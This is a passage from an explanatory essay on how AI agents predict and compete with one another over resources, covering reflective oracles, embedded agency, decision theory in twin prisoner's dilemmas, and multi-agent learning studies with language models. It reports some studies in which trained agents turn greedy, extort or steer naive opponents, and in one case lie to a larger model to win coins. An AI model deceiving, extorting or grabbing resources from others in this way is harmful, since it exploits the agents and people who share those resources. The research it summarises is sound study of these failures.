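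Foster and Young's theorem relies on random changes to the payoffs, which give exact ties between actions probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can create ties, because the players' beliefs include programs that never stop, and the oracle sets what those programs predict. The earlier raider, which values the stores at 3.01 and 1, faces a tie only if it believes the guard protects the rich store with probability exactly 301/401.

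Reflective oracles are a legitimate answer to both theorems, but they don't show that agents without such an oracle could predict each other. The oracle also coordinates the players, replacing the partial coordination that Nachbar said they would need.

### Where would a shared oracle come from?

The results require all players to use the same oracle. The players can have different priors, so this requirement is less restrictive than Aumann's common prior. But Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Neither is a good model for rival machines from different developers.

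Suppose the two agents at the well use different oracles. A's oracle is consistent with A pushing ahead and B waiting, and B's is consistent with the reverse. Either oracle would be right if both agents used it. Instead, each agent wrongly predicts that the other will wait, so both push ahead and get nothing. Being able to reason about equally capable agents doesn't help them here, because they resolve the circularity in different ways.

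*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a variant called the reflective universal inductor, which also solves the grain of truth problem. Here too, agents need a way to choose among several equilibria.

### Time limits and early losses

Because the oracle is only limit-computable, an agent that has to decide today whether to seize a region can consult the current approximation of the oracle but can't tell whether its answer is final. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which shares authors with Wyeth and colleagues' paper, calls reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, but says its main limitation, a serious one, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

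A forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, considers oracles that answer questions only about programs that stop within a time limit. Giving each call its own limit fails because a program can pass an unfinished calculation to the oracle with a longer limit, and repeat this until the calculation is done. The post therefore places a single limit on the whole chain of calls, which should make the oracle computable. The post describes its results as "super-preliminary", and a commenter doubted that the proof of the oracle's existence was rigorous but expected it to work.

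The other difficulty is that the guarantees cover only the long run. Suppose that each season an agent gets 1 by leaving its neighbour alone, or 3 by taking resources from a harmless neighbour. A fierce neighbour would respond by destroying everything the agent has, so the agent would get nothing that season or in any later one. With a 10% chance that the neighbour is harmless, taking yields an average of 0.3 a season, so a Bayes-optimal agent leaves the neighbour alone. If the neighbour is harmless, the agent gets 2 less than it could every season and never learns that taking was safe.

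A Thompson-sampling agent does well against a harmless neighbour but eventually ruins itself against a fierce one. Staying away gives it no new evidence, so each draw has the same 10% chance of making it attack. The chance that it has ruined itself is 65% after ten draws and 90% after 22, and approaches 100% as the draws continue. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current position. Once the agent has lost everything, every policy is worth zero, so whichever one it follows is a best response.

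Leike and colleagues recognise that one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. Such losses are likely to be common in a contest over resources. A burned bit in the Bit Universe never recovers, and a rival that gains an early lead may use it to prevent any later contest. What happens early, while the agents still predict each other badly, may then determine how the resources are divided.

### Rebuilding the resource model

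To include rivals as capable as the agent, the resource model would need several changes:

- Every agent has its own pool of resources and its own utility function, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- One program F replaces the separate transition functions. It takes the state of the whole universe and every agent's actions and allocations, and gives the next state and pools. It may involve chance and consult the oracle, and it lets a seizure in one region lead to reprisals in another.
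- F includes rules for what happens when two agents try to take the same unit, such as who gets it and how much they destroy in fighting over it.
- The model specifies what each agent observes, and strategies become policies that respond to those observations.

Each agent would then ask the oracle which action leads to higher expected utility. This would be fully general-purpose prediction, since the agent uses the same kind of query whether the results depend on sunlight or on a rival. Wyeth and colleagues prove that computable games of this kind have policies that are all best responses to each other, and that programs with the oracle can follow them. If the rebuilt game were finite, ordinary game theory would already guarantee an equilibrium. The oracle adds an account of how agents could reach one without treating other players as a special kind of object.

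The theorems about cheap lunches would also have to change, because the damage *L* that an owner inflicts in response to a seizure would depend on what the owner wants and expects. Against an equal, the agent might seize the region in one equilibrium and leave it alone in another, so a theorem would have to state whether it covers all equilibria or only some.

If the region contains the well, the rebuilt model would allow three equilibria: A gets 3, B gets 3, or each pushes ahead half the time. The modeller would select one by choosing an oracle. The model would also leave out fights in which each agent pushes ahead because it wrongly expects the other to wait, since agents who know the game and share an oracle don't make that mistake. They would collide only in the third equilibrium, a quarter of the time, with both knowing the odds.

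## What changes when an agent predicts itself as well as the others?

The agents in the rebuilt resource model know that their rivals reason about them, but each is still a *decoupled* agent, meaning that it treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. This works if the other agents respond only to its actions, but it is incomplete if their behaviour also depends on the kind of agent it is.

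Suppose two machines of the same make approach a store from opposite sides. They can't see each other, and neither has read the other's code, but each one's decision is still good evidence of what the other will decide, because both run the same program. An *embedded* agent can use this evidence because it models itself as part of the world it predicts, whereas a decoupled agent can't, because none of its beliefs connect its own policy with the rest of the world.

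### Agents inside their environment

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring set out a formal framework for such agents, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on embedded and evolving AI, notes that a real agent depends on its environment for resources and is vulnerable to spying, manipulation and damage. It also reports Orseau and Ring's earlier result that, when the environment can alter agents' memories, an agent that chooses at random can earn more than a deterministic one because its choices are unpredictable. The guard of the two stores benefits from randomness for the same reason.

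*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI and the agent in the resource model are both like Alexei.

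For Emmy, it is hard even to define what choosing means. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button. Emmy's decision is one more fact about her world, and if she knows herself well, she may already know what it will be. Suppose she is certain that she won't take action A. The probability of a result B given A is then

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

which is undefined, so she can't compare A with what she is going to do.

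An agent that reasons by proof can choose the worse option because of what it proves about its own choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. A proof of that statement would make the agent take the $5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, it can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds the proof if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5.

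### From self-prediction to universes

An agent can predict itself without being embedded. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible futures. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which learns to predict its own actions instead. At each step it picks the action that looks best if it then behaves as it predicts. Because it has chosen better actions than it predicted in the past, it learns to expect further improvements, and under certain assumptions its behaviour approaches AIXI's.

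One of these assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible. Catt and colleagues didn't prove that this assumption can be met, but Wyeth and colleagues have since done so using reflective oracles. Self-AIXI is still a decoupled agent, meaning that it keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, and neither set affects the other.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper from November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, merge the two sets of beliefs. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole *universes*. A universe is a process that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, and it may contain other agents. Let *h* be the history so far, w(λ | h) the agent's probability for universe λ, and ρ its overall forecast, averaged over universes. When the agent takes action *a*, it updates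 its beliefs:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

An agent that predicts itself updates its beliefs on its own action, then updates them again on what it observes. A decoupled agent skips the first update because it doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the world.

For example, suppose two agents are about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each runs either a program that cooperates or one that defects. One agent assigns a 45% probability to both running the cooperating program, 45% to both running the defecting one, and 5% to each of the two mixed cases. Before it considers its own choice, it gives the other agent a 50% chance of cooperating. That chance is 90% given that it cooperates itself and 10% given that it defects, although neither agent's choice affects the other's.

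### Measuring similarity

Meulemans and colleagues measure this link as shared information. If a universe λ consists of the agent's policy π and an environment ν, its degree of *functional similarity* is

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π) and w(ν) are the probabilities of the policy and the environment taken separately. In the example, each program has a probability of one half, so a universe with two matching programs scores log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. A mixed universe scores about −2.3 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the agent were certain that the programs matched and 0 if it thought they were unrelated. If the score is 0 for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

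Agents can be similar because they share an origin, like AI systems built on the same base model or animals that share genes, or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a similar problem. In either case, an agent can predict what a similar rival would do in a situation that has never come up by considering what it would do itself.

An agent whose prior favours short programs will believe to some extent in links between itself and its environment, because a program for a universe with two copies of the agent can include the agent's code once and use it twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any prior of Solomonoff's kind, the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are connected, and that for any chosen number of bits, there are pairs of agent and environment whose similarity exceeds it. They also suggest that simplicity justifies a high initial probability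 that the other agent is a copy.

That suggestion is less certain than the theorem. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to specify, so its weight is near 2^−1000, while a universe that pairs the agent with one particular other program of the same length has a weight of about 2^−2000. But there are around 2^1000 such programs, so the universes containing them could together weigh about as much as the one with two copies. The copy therefore gets a much larger share than any single rival of the same length, but not necessarily more than all of them combined.

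### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. The theory treats the choice as an outside intervention that doesn't change the copy's decision. Defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, so it defects. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had cooperated, it could infer that its copy had too, for a payoff of 2. Learning that it had defected would mean a payoff of only 1, so it cooperates. Two causal agents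 end up with 1 each, and two evidential agents with 2 each.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Let *x* be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, and *y* the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating is worth 2x, and defecting is worth 3y + (1 − y), or 1 + 2y. An evidential agent therefore cooperates if

x − y > 1/2

If the other agent is equally likely to match either choice, cooperating is worth more than defecting only when the chance of a match is above 75%. In the example with two programs the chance is 90%, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Trust alone isn't enough, because an agent that thinks the other has a 95% chance of cooperating regardless of its own choice should defect under both theories.

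### Finding out that the other is a copy

Agents that don't know they are copies may be able to work it out. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical evidential agents that play this game repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first *k* rounds if its opponent does too. After *k* rounds in which both defect, the probability that the other is a copy is

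α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

An unrelated opponent is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, so x − y is the probability that the other agent is a copy of it. The agent starts cooperating when this probability exceeds one half.

Suppose α is 10%, 1% of the prior is on a policy of always defecting, and half of the remaining defecting policies switch to cooperation after each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability of a copy | Next move |
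|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 18% | defect |
| 2 | 30% | defect |
| 3 | 45% | defect |
| 4 | 61% | cooperate |

Both agents do the same calculation, so both cooperate from the fifth round on, and each further match makes them more confident. If α were below about 1%, the probability would never reach one half and they would defect forever. The same two agents, with the same payoffs, can therefore settle into permanent cooperation or defection depending on their initial value of α.

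### Embedded equilibria

Two evidential twins that cooperate are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could get a payoff of 3 by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that account for similarity between agents.

A *subjective embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies and beliefs that meets two conditions. First, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its choice reveals about the others. Second, those beliefs give the right probabilities to everything that actually happens.

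In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on how to judge actions that none of them takes. They share a distribution *q* over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related, for example by kinship or because a designer made them identical. If ν is the real universe, an agent considering action *a* after history *h* predicts observation *e* with probability

- ν(e | h, a) if the action has a positive probability in the real universe
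- q(e | h, a) if it doesn't

so an action the agent never takes no longer leads to 0/0. For twins, *q* puts nearly all its weight on both cooperating and both defecting. A twin that considers defecting then expects 1 instead of 3, and mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection isn't one under this *q*, since a twin that considers cooperating expects 2. If *q* instead holds the other agents' policies fixed, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

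Aumann's correlated equilibrium also links the players' actions, through private recommendations. But a player who considers ignoring a recommendation assumes that the others will still follow theirs, so cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma isn't a correlated equilibrium either.

The main convergence theorem covers the same kind of repeated game as Kalai and Lehrer's. It has three conditions:

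- *Grain of truth.* Each agent gives some weight to the real universe, which includes the agent itself.
- *Grain of uncertainty.* Each agent gives every possible history a positive probability, including those in which it acts out of character.
- *Best response.* Each agent follows the best policy according to its beliefs, counting its own actions as evidence.

For any small number ε, there is then a time after which the agents are, with probability above 1 − ε, in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may be off by up to ε. If they all start with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. Reflective oracles or the reflective universal inductor can meet the grain-of-truth condition.

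In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium because they treat each other's choices as independent. Decoupled agents can also cooperate in the twin game if they don't know its rules. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which such an agent suspects that its environment copies whatever it does. It cooperates under the same condition on α as the embedded agent, but because it falsely believes that its own move causes the other's. The embedded agent has a better reason to take seriously the possibility that the two moves will match, because two copies of one program are more plausible than an environment that copies its every move.

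### Two similar agents and one stock

In the first prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource, each agent gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each evidential agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability *p*. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3*p* and grabbing has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so the agent holds back if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two agents running the same program could therefore preserve a resource that two unrelated agents would use up, without an agreement or threat of punishment.

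The required similarity rises with the temptation. If an agent that grabs alone gets G, the condition becomes

p > G / (G + 2)

which is 91% when G is 20 and 98% when G is 100. When one side could seize something enormous, even small doubts about whether the other really is a copy are enough to make an evidential agent grab.

At the well, each agent gets nothing if both push ahead and 2 if both wait. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. When *p* is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) for pushing ahead and 1 + *p* for waiting, so an evidential agent waits whenever *p* is above one half. Two such agents both wait and get 2 each, an outcome that no reflective oracle would produce for decoupled agents.

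Thinking alike gives the raider and the guard no joint benefit, because whatever one gains the other loses. If the raider is sure that a guard of the same design will pick the same store, it expects to gain nothing whichever store it picks.

### Is the agent's own choice evidence?

Causal decision theorists deny that an agent has a reason to cooperate because its copy will do the same. The copy's decision doesn't depend on the agent's, since if someone tampered with one of them to make it defect, the other would still cooperate. Causal decision theorists can also explain why two copies that follow evidential decision theory get more. An agent does better in a pair that cooperates, but each agent in that pair would still have got 1 more by defecting.

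Evidence can also mislead an agent when no similar reasoning is involved. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes some machines grab resources and also makes their batteries fail early. Grabbing does not harm the battery, but an evidential agent that was unsure whether it had the fault might leave free resources alone, because grabbing would be evidence that its battery will fail early. A defender can reply that an agent that has already noticed its own urge to grab learns nothing more about the fault by acting on it. But by the same argument, an agent that already knows what it will do learns nothing about its twin by doing it.

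Meulemans and colleagues think causal decision theory is right for an agent that is separate from what it models. But an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe develops, not an intervention from outside, and ignoring what the decision reveals would make the agent's predictions worse. This is a good argument about prediction, but a causal theorist can accept all of those predictions and still deny that they are reasons for action. The two sides agree about what the twins will do but disagree about which comparison makes a choice rational.

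Under a third theory, *functional decision theory*, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. This leads the agent to cooperate with a copy of itself, but it requires reasoning about a program giving an output that it logically can't give. The same difficulty arises in the example of the $5 and $10 bills. Meulemans and colleagues say that nobody has yet defined such reasoning mathematically. Their own agent avoids this reasoning because it is uncertain which program it is running.

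### Beliefs that nobody tests

Twins that always cooperate never see what would happen if one of them defected, so nothing they observe can confirm or refute each twin's belief that the other would defect too.

This weakness is severe when agents don't know the rules of the game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Dogmatic priors like those that kept the guard and the raider from experimenting are enough to do this. Subjective embedded equilibrium therefore rules out no deterministic behaviour unless one also restricts the agents' beliefs.

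The same is true of the subjective version of Nash equilibrium, but embedded agents can also get stuck in another way. An embedded agent may think that its own decision to enter a region would be evidence that it lives in a universe where things go badly for it. Thompson sampling could make the agent test such beliefs, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting the method to embedded agents for future work.

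### Rivals that are not alike

If an evidential agent believes that a rival's choice is unrelated to its own, then *x* equals *y* and it defects, as a causal agent would. Embedded agents with this belief converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do.

An agent can also mistake a rival that runs a different program for a copy of itself. Against a rival that always defects, the agent with an α of 10% sees four matching moves and cooperates in the fifth round. The rival defects again, which proves that it isn't a copy, so the agent loses 1 unit and defects from then on. Matching moves are evidence of a matching program, but a more capable rival could imitate them without sharing the program, cooperating for a hundred rounds and defecting only when the stock was exceptionally large.

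Even where the reasoning works, it protects only those whose choices resemble the agent's. Suppose two copies of one machine share a stock of resources, and people live in a nearby region. Each machine might leave the stock alone because the other would reason the same way. But the people's decisions reveal little about the machines' decisions and depend little on the program the machines run, so neither machine has the same reason to spare the region.

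## What happens when learning systems treat one another as fixed surroundings?

Developers rarely build AI agents that treat their own choices as evidence about others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) observe that developers usually train each agent as if it were alone, treating any other agents as part of a fixed environment. This single-agent approach can go wrong when agents react to each other. In one case the paper cites, programs competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites accidentally created so much traffic that some of the sites went down.

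### Why experience goes out of date

A reinforcement learner does more of whatever earned high rewards in the past. This works if its environment is *stationary*, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of producing each result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment containing other learners isn't stationary, because those learners change their behaviour as they learn.

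For example, suppose A and B repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma over a resource. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. While B holds back in 80% of rounds, A gets an average of 4.2 by grabbing and 2.4 by holding back, so A learns to grab. B's new data then come from rounds in which A grabs, so B learns to grab too. A's estimate of 4.2 is now out of date, since A gets only 1 by grabbing.

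A's forecast was wrong, but a perfect forecast wouldn't have changed its choice in a single round, because grabbing gives A a better result whatever B does. A's more serious mistake was ignoring how its own grabbing would change what B learned. When learners end up in conflict, the cause may therefore be poor prediction, opposed incentives or both.

### Early experiments

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) is an early study of agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. All the learners that played against the reciprocating strategy tit-for-tat learned to play optimally. Learners that faced each other had more trouble, because neither started out reciprocating and each one's environment kept changing as the other adapted. Among these, the learners with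 longer histories to draw on, lookup tables for memory and longer periods of experimentation did best.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied competition for resources in a simple video game called Gathering. Two agents each earn 1 point for every apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to get more of the apples. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment and discarded old data to keep up with the other's changing behaviour.

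Leibo and colleagues found that, after 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer. They did not measure how well the agents predicted each other, but when they paired peaceful policies with aggressive ones, the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that predicted its rival perfectly would still have done better with the aggressive policy, so incentives are enough to explain the conflict.

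### Anticipating what the other will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner, called LOLA, that takes account of its effect on the other agent's learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA tries to increase

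V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent is about to make as it learns. This gives the update

δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the learning step sizes. A naive learner uses only δ · ∇₁V₁. The extra term combines how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy with how much agent 1 can redirect agent 2's learning.

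In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that each agent holds back half the time. If A's moves don't depend on B's, B gains an average of 1.5 per round by grabbing, so it learns to grab. But B is 3.5 better off, on average, when A holds back than when A grabs. If B's holding back in one round makes A at least 43 percentage points more likely to hold back in the next, B does at least as well by holding back, even counting only those two rounds. The extra term therefore pushes A towards reciprocating.

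Foerster and colleagues compared naive learners with LOLA agents over 50 training runs in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, naive learners developed nearly deterministic strategies that an opponent could exploit, while LOLA agents learned to choose each side half the time.

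In those tests, LOLA agents had exact access to each other's policies. A harder test used the Coin Game, where agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners ignored the colours. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's policies, but only about 60% of the time when they had to estimate the other's policy from its moves. Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the estimates. They did not report the size of these errors, but the incentives were the same in both cases, so the comparison is good evidence that poor prediction can reduce cooperation.

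LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so two LOLA agents are both wrong about each other. One could design a second-order agent that expects to face LOLA, then a third-order agent that expects to face the second-order one, and so on without end. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When a second-order agent played against LOLA, both did worse, with the second-order agent averaging −1.17 and LOLA −1.14. Stopping at the first level therefore worked well in this game, though it did not solve the problem of mutual prediction.

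### Language models dividing coins

Large language models learn many human norms from their training data, which might make them more cooperative than small networks trained from scratch. Piche and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used a standard single-agent method to train each model against itself in three repeated games, and the models became greedy in all three.

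In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, each agent gets a share in proportion to its claim.

| Claims | Winning hand gets | Losing hand gets | Average |
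|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim all ten | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Winning hand claims ten, losing hand claims none | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Both agents have the winning hand equally often in the long run, so they do best by giving the coins to whoever values them more. The trained agents truthfully told each other their hands, so they could not have been confused about who valued the coins more, but both still claimed all ten coins. In a single round, claiming all ten is the best choice whatever the other agent claims, so a better forecast of the other's claim would not have helped. Piche and colleagues measured rewards and not predictions, but this pattern suggests that the main problem was the incentive to be greedy, which the training method did not offset.

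They then tried *Advantage Alignment*, a method that pursues the same aim as LOLA but is practical for large models. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round *t* according to its advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where the sum covers all earlier rounds *k*, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If earlier rounds went well for agent 1, it learns to favour actions that help agent 2. If they went badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt agent 2.

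Over eight runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 in Trust-and-Split when paired with each other. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0. In two of the eight runs, the agents still ended up greedy. The method also requires the other agent's advantages during training, and developers of rival systems may not want to share them.

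Naive learning doesn't always lead to greed. When Piche and colleagues trained a naive learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, much as Sandholm and Crites's learners did against tit-for-tat. But against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, it learned to cheat. It might insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model would accept this, so its loss did come partly from poor judgement.

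### Steering another model's learning

A learner that treats others as fixed is also vulnerable to an opponent that accounts for how it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as such an opponent, called a *shaper*. A naive learner updates its policy after each game of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after its opponent has updated several times, and it does so to increase its total reward over the whole period. It can therefore learn which of its moves change the opponent in ways that increase that reward.

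The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper results come from five runs per game. The naive pairs had five runs in the first two games and ten in the others.

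In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The opponent ended up with 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself 1.00 by always defecting. The loss therefore came from how the opponent learned rather than from its incentives.

Chicken resembles the earlier example of two agents at a well, where each would like to push ahead while the other waits. In every run with two naive learners, one pushed ahead and the other gave way, but which one pushed ahead varied. The shaper always got its preferred equilibrium. Here the ability to anticipate the other's learning determined which agent got the better deal, whereas in the theory of reflective oracles this depends on the choice of oracle.

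In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer for anyone who doubts the other. Although both want the same outcome, 90% of the naive pairs ended up hunting hares. The shaper overcame this coordination failure in every run.

The same skill can help or harm the opponent, depending on the shaper's goals. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's rewards so that it did best when both cooperated. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation. They also gave an ordinary learner a summary of past play like the shaper's, but this alone did not make it an effective shaper. They measured only behaviour and rewards, so how accurately either agent could forecast the other's next move can't be determined from their results.

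### Inferring what a co-player is like

A learner may also meet many different opponents and have to work out which kind it is facing. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

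Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with fixed rules. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to infer what an opponent was like from its moves.

One type of agent uses a neural network that predicts the whole sequence of moves and rewards, including its own moves. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option, then chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

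p(a) · exp(β · Q(a))

where p(a) is the network's prediction of its own action, Q(a) is the average simulated reward and β controls how strongly that reward affects the choice. Another type, called A2C, makes no such forecasts. It learns from rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Over ten runs, both types learned to cooperate with other learners.

Weis and colleagues then told the agents at the start of each game which opponent they faced, including its exact policy if it was one of the simple ones. Both types now learned to defect against each other. Better information about the opponent had made the outcome worse. Their explanation has three steps, which they also tested separately:

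1. An agent that faces varied, unidentified opponents learns to adapt during a game.
2. An opponent can exploit this by *extortion*, which means rewarding the agent just enough to make it cooperate while keeping the larger share.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so the opponent has less influence over it. Removing the simple opponents also led to mutual defection, because the agents no longer had reason to learn to adapt. Cooperation was less stable when Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extortionists against each other. These agents moved towards cooperation at first but returned to defection in some of the five runs.

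The network is trained to minimise its prediction errors, but Weis and colleagues report rewards and rates of cooperation, not the accuracy of its forecasts. Still, a lack of information does not easily explain why agents that knew their opponents defected.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

Language-model agents can also share a resource without further training, by reading a record of past rounds and deciding how much to take. Several recent studies use GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, the agents choose their catches at the same time. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

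Five agents that each take 10 units a round leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can catch 600 units over the whole game. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80 after one round and 40 after two. In the third round, the agents plan to catch 60 units, which is more than the lake holds, so the lake collapses after yielding at most 160 units.

A group might overfish because its members miscalculate how the fish stock regrows or underestimate what others will take. But an agent might also predict both correctly and still take too much, because it keeps all of its extra catch and shares the later loss with everyone. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's five measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. All five describe outcomes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking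 each agent to forecast the others' catches before every round would help to distinguish them.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource. It proposes comparing agents with two benchmarks. The first is the plan a single manager would follow, which shows whether the resource could have lasted. The second is how self-interested users would behave, depending on how much they care about the future. A group that closely matches the second benchmark probably has an incentive problem, although shared mistakes could produce a similar result.

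Some experiments also make prediction easier than it would be among rivals. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a lake whose capacity may shrink, and write and vote on laws to govern it. Before voting, they see the results of a trial run of each law, so they don't have to predict all its effects themselves. A single model also plays every agent, as in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent may therefore predict the others more easily than it would predict a system from another developer.

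Unequal power can make a resource harder to preserve. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a renewable pool that starts with $120, for up to 12 rounds, with five runs in each condition. Each agent keeps what it takes, and the group shares the rest equally. Agents with equal power keep the pool near its capacity, but it collapses earlier and more often when some have more power than others. Poor arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain these collapses, since equally powerful agents can preserve the pool. The cause could be greed among the powerful or mistakes about what the others would take.

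## When do agents fight over resources they could divide?

Agents that drain a shared pool end up with less than they could have had by agreement. The same is usually true of agents that fight over a resource, because fighting uses up or destroys part of what they want. The agent in the resource model trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

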